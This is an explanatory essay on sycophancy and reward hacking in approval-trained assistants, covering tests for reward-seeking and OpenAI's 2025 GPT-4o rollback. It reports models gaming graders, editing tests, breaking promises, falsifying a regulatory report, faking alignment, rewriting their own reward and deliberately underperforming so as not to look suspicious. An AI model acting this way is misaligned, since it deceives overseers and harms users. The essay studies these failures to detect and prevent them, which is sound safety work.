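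## Telling a learned trick from general intelligence

An assistant trained on approval can become very good at reading people. When a worried user asks about the coffee kiosk, it may acknowledge the worry before mentioning the rent, soften the bad news and end with what the user hoped to hear. A developer who sees this while approval scores rise may conclude that the assistant has become more intelligent in general.

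The behaviour shows a real ability, because the assistant has to recognise worry in a message that never mentions it. But a language model learns much of this ability from ordinary text, before anyone rewards it for approval, and the later training may only change how often the model uses it. Tencent's emotion training, for instance, left mathematical ability almost unchanged. The rule behind the behaviour can also be trivial, as when one of Williams and colleagues' assistants decided whom to harm by the user's favourite colour.

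### Two definitions of general intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as, roughly, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formal version gives each agent π a single number:

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more.

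In this definition, the reward is part of the environment. Conversations about business plans that end in a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are one environment, and the same conversations scored by whether the owner is solvent two years later are another. An assistant that flatters every owner does well in the first and badly in the second. Even a perfect result in a single environment adds very little to the total. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe adds at most about one millionth, and a program that imitates a human user would be far longer than 20 bits.

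Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that Υ is only asymptotically computable, so a practical test has to approximate it. The weights it gives to environments are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify giving simple ones more weight. Neither problem makes the approval score a measure of general intelligence, because the score would still come from one environment under any reasonable weights.

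In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from those it has already met. He objects to measuring intelligence by performance at all, because skill is only the output of this process, and a developer can raise it to almost any level with enough training data.

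Suppose two assistants each win approval in 80% of conversations, but one needed a million rated messages to get there and the other needed fifty. If both started with the same knowledge, the second is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. A developer could test for this by moving an assistant to an unfamiliar product, such as a tutoring service where students prefer hints to answers, and counting how many rated conversations it needs before it does well. If approval training made the assistant more intelligent in this sense, it should need fewer than the model did before that training.

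Chollet's tests, the ARC-AGI benchmarks, use puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. It also warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially. A developer who wants to claim a general improvement therefore needs several kinds of unfamiliar task, none scored by approval.

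### Could maximising one reward be enough?

A serious counterargument is that maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment could produce general intelligence, as David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose in *Reward is enough* (2021). A squirrel that only has to avoid hunger still needs to see, climb, remember where it buried its nuts and keep other squirrels away from them. On this view, nobody has to design each ability separately, because maximising the reward in that environment requires all of them.

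The argument applies well to approval. Users ask an assistant about subjects as different as code, tax returns, quarrels and bereavements, and many notice when an answer is wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 chats, the assistant earned the most approval by giving the right answer except when the user was mistaken. To do that, it has to know the right answer and recognise which users would rather not hear it. Maximising approval therefore takes more ability than being honest, and strong enough training on approval might produce that ability.

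Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) takes the idea further by proposing that agents learn from long streams of their own experience. Their "grounded" rewards would come from the world instead of from a person who judges an answer before seeing its results. User feedback would guide which grounded rewards to pursue. If the kiosk's owner asked for help earning a living, the system would reward the agent for cups sold and rent paid. If the owner became unhappy with the results, that feedback would change the mix of rewards.

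This proposal is very different from training a chatbot on clicks, and Sutton has not treated today's language models as proof of the hypothesis. He considers them about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating what it has learned. An assistant trained on a fixed set of old clicks does not do this.

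Peter Vamplew and colleagues dispute the assumption that the reward can be a single number. Silver and colleagues had written that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and had treated methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues that several rewards should be kept separate, and that maximising a single one risks unsafe or unethical behaviour even where it produces intelligence.

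A weighted sum of approval and accuracy can miss a balanced answer. Suppose three answers score 10 for approval and 0 for accuracy, 0 for approval and 10 for accuracy, and 4 for both. Whatever weights the developer chooses, one of the lopsided answers gets the highest total. The balanced answer wins if the reward is the lower of the two scores, but defenders of scalar reward can point out that this is still a single number. Separate rewards are more useful when the developer doesn't yet know the right trade-off or expects it to change.

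In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes accepts Silver and Sutton's view that reinforcement learning could produce extremely capable agents, and argues that this is why their proposal is dangerous. An agent that maximises positive user feedback has a reason to deceive or pressure users into giving it, and a more capable agent will find more ways to do so. Letting unhappy users correct the reward doesn't solve this, because the agent can also gain by hiding problems from them.

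Byrnes and Silver disagree mainly about what a very capable agent would do, while Vamplew and colleagues also question whether a scalar reward is an adequate account of intelligence. None of them claims that a high approval score shows general ability. Silver and colleagues make a prediction about powerful learning in a rich environment, and a ten-point rise in approval on one chat product is a much smaller result. Even if the prediction is correct, the assistant may have gained those ten points by learning an easier way to win approval than becoming more intelligent.

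### Three explanations and how to test them

An assistant that reward hacks may have learned a surface feature that earns clicks, such as exclamation marks or Meta's farewells. It may have learned a rule that depends on the type of user, such as praising dependent users and correcting independent ones. Or it may have become reward-seeking, giving the answers it believes its grader will score highly. The grader is whatever process scores the answers, including a reward model.

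A developer can test whether a surface feature, such as exclamation marks, explains a rise in approval by banning it and generating new answers. Suppose approval was 50% before training and 60% after, and falls to 51% with the ban. The feature then accounts for nine of the ten points. If approval only falls to 58%, most of the gain came from something else. The developer should also try banning an equally common but irrelevant feature, to check whether any ban lowers approval by making the writing worse.

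The ban matters because a feature can spread just by appearing in good answers. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, a trait spread this way even though it had no effect on the reward. If exclamation marks spread this way, removing them would not lower approval.

The developer can test for a rule about users by keeping the plan the same and changing only the cues about the user, as in the paired prompts described earlier. If the verdict changes, the assistant is responding to the cues. This does not rule out reward-seeking, because an assistant that believes the user is its grader would also change its answer to suit the user.

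The remaining test changes what the model believes its grader wants but keeps the question and the user the same. The table shows the result each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Ban the feature | Change the cues about the user | Change the belief about the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface feature | Most of the gain in approval disappears | Little change | Little change |
| Rule about types of user | Most of the gain remains | The advice changes with the cues | Little change |
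| Reward-seeking | The assistant may win approval in another way | The advice changes if the user's reaction seems to affect the score | The behaviour follows the new belief |

These explanations can all be partly true of the same assistant. It might use exclamation marks with everyone, praise only dependent users, and reason about its grader only when a request looks like a test. Measuring the size of each effect is therefore more informative than choosing one explanation.

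### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An easy way to run the belief test is to tell the assistant in the prompt what its grader wants, but this is unreliable because models sometimes recognise it as a test, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a trap and wrote the code that the users preferred. Reading the model's reasoning can also miss reward-seeking. On tests designed to reveal it, two versions of OpenAI's o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but acted to suit it in 39% to 42%.

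The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed the belief through further training. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, describing a world where the belief was true. In one set, graders rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. A second set swapped the two preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set, then gave both copies the same programming tasks. The documents never showed an AI model following either preference, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

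The conflict between grader and user is essential to the design. In early trials, the researchers taught models only one party's preference, and the models inferred that everyone else shared it. A model might then write comprehensions because it thought users would like them. With the conflict, the researchers could measure how far behaviour followed the grader:

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the feature) − logit(rate when the other party prefers it)

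The logit of a rate p is log(p / (1 − p)). It makes changes in the rate comparable even when a behavior is already very common or very rare. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party each time. On three other kinds of task, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model, which already favoured the grader. A single positive gap therefore does not show that approval training caused it, so a developer should run the test both before and after that training.

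The main experiment used four versions of o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew between the earliest and latest versions. Results for conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The researchers considered other explanations, including better absorption of the documents and longer reasoning in later versions, but found none that explained the growth. OpenAI had separately found that o3 reasoned more about the test situation itself as its capabilities training progressed.

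A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about whether the model should finish the task or be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
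|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The belief multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. The versions differed similarly when the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a regulatory report. The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so an ordinary honesty test could have made it look better.

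The evidence that training caused this comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short coding tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, and did not replicate the effect. Olmo's training may not produce reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively before the method worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that the model did not adopt the beliefs.

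The results also don't show that a chat assistant trained on thumbs-up clicks becomes reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular setting, and suggest that a model might use simple rules about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training. To test an approval-trained assistant, a developer would also have to separate what the user prefers from what the grader rewards. One set of documents could describe users who prefer paragraphs and a scoring model that gives higher scores to bullet points, and a second set could swap the two preferences. Formatting is a sensible feature to start with because neither choice is dishonest.

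### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

The usual way to correct a surface trick is to train on more varied tasks. If exclamation marks earn approval on a companion app but not in legal advice, training on both lowers the average reward for using them. The same variety may encourage reward-seeking, because working out what the grader wants raises reward in every setting.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, expresses this idea mathematically. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they checked it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. It predicts that, with the same computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

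Suppose 10,000 training conversations are split evenly across a number of settings. A trick that works in only one setting has 1,000 chances to earn a reward if there are 10 settings, but only 10 chances if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere, such as reward-seeking, has 10,000 chances either way. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which the boundary between learning the narrow tricks and learning the general strategy is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. If reward-seeking is ten times rarer at the start, multiplying the variety of training by some fixed factor can therefore offset the difference.

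If this holds for real assistants, an assistant trained on a single approval signal in one narrow product is more likely to learn a trick or a rule about users, while one trained across many tasks and graders is more likely to become a reward-seeker. Most large assistants go through both kinds of training. Højmark and colleagues add that varied training alone cannot penalise a reward-seeker that predicts its graders correctly, because its answers score as well as those of a model whose goal is to help.

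### How a learned hack spreads

A trick learned on one task can change behaviour on others. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used in production. The model learned to cheat on the coding tasks. In tests unrelated to passing code checks, it then also cooperated with malicious actors, attempted sabotage and pretended to share its developers' goals.

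Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still behaved badly when it worked as an agent, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the problem. Three measures worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that the cheat is acceptable. The success of inoculation prompting suggests that the damage came partly from the model learning to do things it believed were forbidden. Højmark and colleagues caution that inoculation is only a partial remedy and can still generalise badly.

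Golechha, Black and Bloom investigated the same question at the UK AI Security Institute. As the title of their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, indicates, they found some of the effect outside Anthropic's production systems. How far a hack spreads therefore seems to depend on the set-up, so a developer can't assume either that it will stay confined or that it will corrupt everything.

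Højmark and colleagues' belief test can help show whether a model has learned something broader than a single hack. A coding model might learn only to mark difficult tests as "skip", which it could do without any concept of a grader. The researchers tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the trained version by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift rose from 2 points to 15. Since the documents used in the belief test never mentioned editing tests, the models had apparently learned a more general tendency to satisfy graders. The difference between the two models matched Redwood's impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned reward-seeking more quickly.

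Experiments with small models suggest that different hacks can share some of the same learned mechanisms. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, confined the learning from hacks that a monitor detected to a separate set of parameters, then deleted those parameters after training. The method could also prevent hacks the monitor had missed, and the model still learned the intended task.

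There is less evidence about flattery. Williams and colleagues' assistant for advice on risky actions also lied about bookings, so one form of approval-seeking spread to another. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of increasingly serious hacks that began with political flattery, and in a small fraction of trials it went on to rewrite its own reward. The intermediate steps included tampering with a checklist, so the experiment doesn't show that flattery alone would lead a model to rewrite its reward.

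### Capable models hack too

Both weak and capable models learn tricks, so a learned trick doesn't show that an assistant is stupid either. The 0.5-billion-parameter model in Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment learned to follow users' suggestions because it was weak at arithmetic. But some of the most capable models also exploit their graders, and Hu and colleagues note that reward hacks have become more sophisticated and varied as models have improved.

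Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that an assistant has broad general ability. If assistants with and without that ability are equally likely to learn flattery from approval training, seeing the assistant flatter users should leave the developer's estimate at 30%. The estimate should change only with evidence that is more likely from one group than the other, such as success on unfamiliar tasks or a hack that requires unusual skill.

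Some hacks require skill. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent testing organisation, in which the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a secret set of tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same tools. These exploits are evidence of programming ability, but only weak evidence of ability in other fields.

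Greater ability can also make a hack more effective and harder to catch. Eshuijs and colleagues found that it made hacks more effective for advice on risky actions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution than it could have, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A less capable model might have submitted the correct answers and been easier to catch.

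## Deciding on release, watching live use and undoing an update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, although some of the company's testers thought the updated model behaved oddly. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The decision to release it is unusually well documented, because OpenAI published two accounts of it and journalists later interviewed many of the people involved.

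### How OpenAI came to release the April 2025 update

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. OpenAI says it tests many small training changes separately, combines them into one model and then evaluates that model for launch. The April candidates included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

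Changes that pass separately can fail together. In an invented example, the main reward scores the critical answer about the coffee kiosk 0.3 higher than the enthusiastic one, and each of three changes moves that gap 0.12 in the enthusiastic answer's favour. The starting model writes the enthusiastic answer 20% of the time, and the optimisation pressure β is 10. Without the changes, training reduces the enthusiastic share to about 1%. With any one change, training reduces it to 4%, which a tester might accept, but with all three, training raises it to 31%.

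The combined model then went through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes what happened next inside the company. Engineers had made many versions of the update and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

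HH also had to pass a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions justified holding back a model with good test results. It launched HH because the users who had tried the model liked it, and completed the rollout on Friday, April 25.

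Users began complaining almost at once. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that they spent the weekend sharing examples of the chatbot's excessive enthusiasm on social media. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

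### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and the Times agree on this sequence but not on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if staff discussed the problem informally but no formal test result identified it, and a warning in a chat channel is easy to overrule because nobody has to answer it.

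The Times also gives return visits a larger role. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. Whether that would help depends on how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction. If it had used return visits, HH would probably have won again.

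The accounts differ most on which version OpenAI restored. OpenAI described it as an earlier version with more balanced responses. According to the Times, it was a March version called GG, which was among "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, also reports that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

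An earlier Journal report, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, suggests why going back a month didn't fix the problem. OpenAI had long trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, and ChatGPT collected millions of these choices a day. Early versions trained heavily on them improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where users vote for the better of two answers. Some staff had warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe. On this account, the model already depended on approval before the thumbs reward added to that dependence, so removing the latest update only partly reduced it.

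### What should block a release

A flattering assistant can be expected to do well in an A/B test, so OpenAI's good ratings were compatible with its testers' unease, though OpenAI treated the two as conflicting evidence. Suppose one update in five is sycophantic, and that sycophantic updates win the A/B test 90% of the time and other updates 60%. Suppose also that testers say the model feels off for 60% of sycophantic updates and 10% of the others.

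Winning the A/B test then raises the probability that an update is sycophantic from 20% to 27%, and the testers' complaint raises it to 69%. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two results are independent once we know whether the update is sycophantic. But as long as users tend to like flattery, a good rating is not evidence against a complaint that the model flatters.

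Testers also make mistakes. In the example, 31% of the updates that win the A/B test and draw a complaint are not sycophantic. People who design a model's personality may dislike a change that helps users, and if every uneasy tester had a permanent veto, few updates would launch. A complaint should instead delay the release long enough for someone to check whether it is right. After the Model Behavior team said that HH validated users too much, OpenAI could have compared HH with older versions on a few hundred paired prompts, probably within days.

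The April case suggests five rules for a developer:

1. Set the limits before seeing any results. There should be separate limits for sycophancy, overcorrection and each severe harm, and a result beyond a limit blocks the release however much users like the model.
2. Treat a missing test as a failed one. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already told them not to be sycophantic. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, yet OpenAI had none in its release process.
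3. Test the combined model, and compare it with a fixed older version as well as the current one.
4. Give the power to block to someone whose targets do not include usage or growth.
5. When ratings and expert judgement conflict, delay and test the specific complaint. Anyone who overrules the experts should put their name to the decision, with the reason and the evidence that would reverse it.

Outsiders can't tell how close OpenAI's process came to the first and fourth rules. The open questions in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by former technologists at US government agencies, include who authorised the release and what score an update needed to be deployed.

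### What OpenAI promised and what followed

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification of them.

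Later documents show progress on testing. OpenAI published a sycophancy score with GPT-5 in August 2025 and added tests of emotional reliance and mental health conversations in October. On these difficult test sets, where 1 is a perfect score, OpenAI scored the August version of GPT-5 at 0.507 for emotional reliance and 0.273 for mental health. The October version scored 0.976 and 0.926. The tests were new, so they could not have blocked the August release. This is another example of a model passing because nobody had measured the problem.

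By July 2026 OpenAI was also using replayed conversations to forecast how often a new model would break its content policies. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it forecast that violations would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% in sexual content and fall from 0.03% to 0.02% in mental health responses. OpenAI judged that the rise did not change the model's overall risk. Absolute rates like these make a release decision easier to examine than scores on difficult test sets do.

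OpenAI's use of approval signals changed less. In December 2025 Altman told staff that the top priority was to improve the models through "better use of user signals", and gave ranking first on LM Arena as an example. The Journal reported that he believed the company had addressed the worst effects of this training and could now benefit from it. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

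### GPT-5.6 Sol and the self-harm test

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for paying ChatGPT users and made the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna the default for everyone else. Both replaced GPT-5.5 Instant. The update's system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives results for OpenAI's adversarial simulated conversations, again as the share of replies that complied with the company's policies.

| Topic | GPT-5.5 Instant, original | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
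|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.965 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Mental health | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |

Compared with the June version, the share of replies about self-harm that broke the policies tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI said that this decline in Sol's performance was statistically significant and that its other results in these tests were largely comparable. In live experiments, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring to check the results and investigate why the offline and live tests gave different results.

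There is a reasonable case for the release. OpenAI built the simulated conversations around its models' past failures, so they exaggerate how often ordinary users see a bad reply. On a separate self-harm test without a simulated user, Sol scored almost the same as the June version (0.934 against 0.937). In the simulations, Sol also scored higher than the version in use in May. The update had benefits, including roughly 60% lower factual error rates on difficult prompts. The live experiments measured undesirable responses, whereas the A/B tests of April 2025 had measured whether users liked the answers.

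This launch may repeat the pattern of April 2025. A test designed to find a particular harm showed that the model had got worse, live data looked fine, and OpenAI launched it. Earlier safeguards had also failed in long adversarial conversations. After the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A short live experiment may include too few such conversations to show a difference.

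The size of the live experiment therefore matters. According to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, OpenAI found that 0.15% of users expressed suicidal intent in a given week. In a week-long experiment with 100,000 users in each group, that would be about 150 people per group. If the old model gave a bad reply to 2% of them and the new model to 4%, we would expect about 3 people in one group and 6 in the other to get one, a difference that chance could easily produce. An 80% chance of detecting the doubling would require about 750,000 users in each group for a week.

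OpenAI has enough users for an experiment of that size, but the card gives neither the number of participants nor a confidence interval. Without them, "no increase" could mean that the harm did not rise or that the experiment could not have detected a rise. The release may have been right, but the published evidence is not enough to tell. Under the rules above, a significant fall on a test of severe harm would have delayed the launch until OpenAI could explain why the test and the experiment disagreed.

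OpenAI partly kept its promise to explain the limitations of incremental updates. The system card reports the lower self-harm score. The public announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026), links to the card but does not mention the score. The announcement also describes the model as offering "a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful", but readers can't check this in the card because it has no section on sycophancy.

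### Watching the assistant after release

One of the first signs of trouble with ChatGPT was praise from its users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who said the chatbot understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. These users would presumably have clicked thumbs-up. At the time, OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

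The developer should keep drawing both random and targeted samples of live conversations. The targeted samples should include long conversations and very heavy users, who look like successes on the usual measures. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, those who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more. Either way, a rise in return visits can include people who are doing badly.

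The reviewer should also look at a user's conversations together. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose team tested GPT-5, found that the model recognized mental health problems better than GPT-4o but could not detect harmful patterns over longer conversations. A reviewer who reads replies one at a time may likewise find nothing wrong with an assistant that gives a user mild encouragement forty times in a week.

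Complaints arrive quickly and take little effort to collect, and they revealed the problem with HH within two days. But they come only from people who notice the flattery and dislike it. HH's praise was so excessive that users joked about it. A subtler version might have pleased the same people and drawn no complaints. Developers should therefore log what people complain about, but never treat a lack of complaints as evidence of safety.

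Drift in tone is hard to see because each update is compared with the one before. Suppose the developer allows an update to raise the rate at which the assistant endorses unsound business plans by up to 5 percentage points. Five updates that each add 4 points would all pass, but together they would raise the rate from 12% to 32%. Running the same prompts every week and comparing the results with those of a year-old version would reveal the change. The restored March version shows the need for an older baseline, since it looked balanced only beside HH.

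Some harms will not show up in ratings. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, or about 560,000 of 800 million weekly users. If an update doubled that share, the average rating would hardly change. Counting these users doesn't show whether the assistant made anyone worse. To find out, the developer can keep a small random group on the previous version for some weeks after release and compare the share of people in each group who show signs of distress. It should end the comparison early if either version is clearly more harmful.

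### Repairs, from the fastest to the slowest

Changing the system prompt takes hours. OpenAI did it on the Sunday night and credited the change with reducing much of the harm before the rollback. But this doesn't change the model's learned preferences, so the flattery may return when a user gives conflicting instructions or a conversation grows long. *FIGS* found that a blunt instruction can also make the assistant cold. Another quick repair is to send risky conversations to a different model. *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes how OpenAI has done this, but it works only if a detector recognises those conversations.

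Steering changes the model's activations as it produces an answer, without retraining it. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, tested this on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model. They gave it programming tasks with corrupted tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. From a small number of labelled transcripts, they found a direction v in the activations that separates reasoning in which the model decides to cheat from reasoning in which it declines. They then capped how far the activations could go in that direction:

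new activation = h − max(0, p − τ) × v

Here h is the original activation, p is how far it lies along v, and τ is the cap. With a cap of 3, an activation with p = 5 moves back to p = 3, and one with p = 1 doesn't change. The simpler alternative shifts every activation by the same amount, whether or not the model is about to cheat.

Without any intervention, the model cheated on 27% of the corrupted tasks. Capping reduced this to 3% or less without a significant loss on the original, solvable tasks. The simpler method, with a direction found by optimisation, worked best. It eliminated cheating in the test, and the model solved 82% of the original tasks, up from 75%. But written rules against cheating in the prompt also reduced the rate to 2%, so steering added little here. Meek and colleagues expect prompts to become less reliable in long tasks and when several agents receive contradictory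 instructions.

The same directions reduced reward hacking on tasks outside programming after the researchers chose new settings using 91 examples. They did not test flattery, studied only one model and relied on a language model to label the results. To use steering against flattery, a developer would need labelled examples of both flattery and deserved praise, and would have to check that the cap does not reduce deserved praise. Papadatos and Freedman's probe suggests that a usable direction may exist, though they found theirs in a reward model. Finding and testing a direction takes time, so steering is a quick repair only if the developer has prepared it in advance.

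A rollback restores a whole earlier model, so its effects are more predictable. The developer needs an earlier version that was good and the computing capacity to serve it, and loses every improvement made since. OpenAI accepted a sycophantic March version to keep that version's technical gains. A developer can lose fewer of these improvements by releasing personality changes separately from ability changes, so that it can undo one and keep the other.

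Retraining can correct the cause, but it is the slowest repair. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, more than three months after the rollback, and described it as less effusively agreeable than GPT-4o. The company tried to withdraw GPT-4o at the same time. Many users found the new model cold, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o.

The company finally retired GPT-4o on February 13, 2026. By then only 0.1% of ChatGPT users chatted with it each day, though that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. According to people the Journal interviewed, officials said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm had been difficult to contain. More than 20,000 people signed petitions about the decision. One user, Brandon Estrella, said the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and helped him repair his relationship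 with his parents.

A developer should take such accounts seriously, because withdrawing a model that people depend on can hurt them. The accounts don't show that the model did more good than harm, since people it harmed badly may be unable or unwilling to sign a petition. But they do show that withdrawal gets harder on users the longer a developer waits. After three days, most users of HH wanted the flattery gone or had hardly noticed it, but after many months some GPT-4o users had built their lives around the model. Developers can make the change easier by giving advance notice, keeping both models available for a period and letting users adjust the new model's warmth. OpenAI now lets users adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm.

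### Commercial and legal pressure

The people who decide on a release also have targets to meet. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange", with goals that included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A person who had worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that training on user signals had produced a "'wow' bump" in daily users. An executive who must raise usage will find it hard to give up a gain like that just because a few testers are uneasy.

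The pressure continued in 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) describes how OpenAI missed monthly sales targets, fell short of its goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and still struggled to keep subscribers. By August 2026, OpenAI was reporting a billion weekly users.

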